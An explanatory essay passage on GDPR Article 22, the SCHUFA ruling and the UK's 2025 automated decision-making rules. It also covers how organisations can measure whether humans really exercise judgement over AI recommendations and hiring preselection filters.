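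Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In one case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender decided, but in December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA.

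The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had a gap in their protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, said it had made no decision.

Of the EU rules, this ruling covers the most preselection because it can apply even when a person formally makes the decision. A hiring score could fall under it if employers almost always reject people who score badly. But someone has to show that the employer draws strongly on the score, and applicants have no access to the records that would prove it. A chart summary produces no score, so the ruling would be hard to extend to summaries.

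British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, and the UK has since rewritten its own rule. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate more of their significant decisions, but they must inform the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

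The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mostly decides what counts as meaningful human involvement, and it published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to a summary by Chambers, a legal publisher, employers are expected to ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A recruiter who signs off a finished shortlist without the power to reopen the search would probably fail this test.

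How the safeguards apply to preselection depends largely on what counts as a "decision". The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO wants to define the word broadly, to cover a conclusion or outcome. On that reading, when software rejects an application that nobody opens, that is a decision with no human involvement, however carefully the recruiter studies the others. It is less clear how the definition applies to an applicant ranked 300th when the recruiter runs out of time after 200. The software rejected nobody and the recruiter made no decision about that applicant, but the ranking determined the result.

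Practice seems to lag well behind the rule. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often rely solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. In its assessment of the guidance's likely effects, the ICO (2026) also says that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently.

### What an override rate leaves out

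Regulators and courts will want evidence that people are really deciding. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, but it doesn't measure how good their decisions are. Suppose two doctors each reject five of 100 recommendations from a system that is right 95 times. Both have an override rate of 5%, but one rejects the five wrong answers and gets all 100 patients right, while the other rejects five right answers, accepts the five wrong ones and gets 90 right.

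*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no correct rate for rejecting AI recommendations, so researchers judge reliance by whether the advice was right. If a hospital set a target of 5 per cent, its doctors could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding wrong advice, and overriding right advice. These categories would distinguish the two doctors, but they don't show what the AI contributed, because a doctor who follows right advice might have reached the same answer without it.

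For that, someone has to record the person's first answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two measures that depend on it:

- how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs was wrong;
- how often people keep their own answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong.

To test whether a person is exercising judgement, an organisation can measure how often they accept the AI's correct recommendations and how often they reject its incorrect ones. A person who approves everything scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second, while a person who ignores the AI scores the opposite. Someone who exercises judgement should do reasonably well on both.

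*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals keep the same kind of record, covering the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and check it for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Average accuracy can hide both kinds of change. In one experiment the review describes, 20 people scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy recommendations were 69.8 per cent accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2 per cent accurate after. The AI may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected some people and misled about as many.

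Counting revisions has the same weakness as counting overrides. In the responsibility trial, doctors in the equal-responsibility and dynamic-responsibility groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, but their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points.

A hospital could ask doctors for a first answer on a random 5 per cent of cases. This would take less time than asking on every case, though doctors might take more care on the sampled cases than on the others. The hospital could also add to the queue old cases in which the AI's advice is known to be wrong, and count how many people notice. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Asking people how hard they thought is less reliable. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say that no simple method of measuring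 engagement exists yet and propose a questionnaire. But the shoppers who read AI summaries often misjudged how much a summary had influenced them.

All of these measures miss preselection. A recruiter can record an honest first opinion of each of 40 forwarded applications, reject all bad advice and score perfectly, while the other 160 stay unread. To measure the filter's influence, the employer has to change what the recruiter sees. For example, it could add ten randomly chosen rejected applications to some recruiters' lists, without scores or marks. If recruiters choose these applicants about as often as the forwarded ones, the filter has been deciding between people the recruiters consider equally good. If they choose none of them over many lists, they would probably have turned those people down anyway. The test needs many lists because, if only four of the 160 rejected applicants are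 worth choosing, only about one list in four will include any of them.
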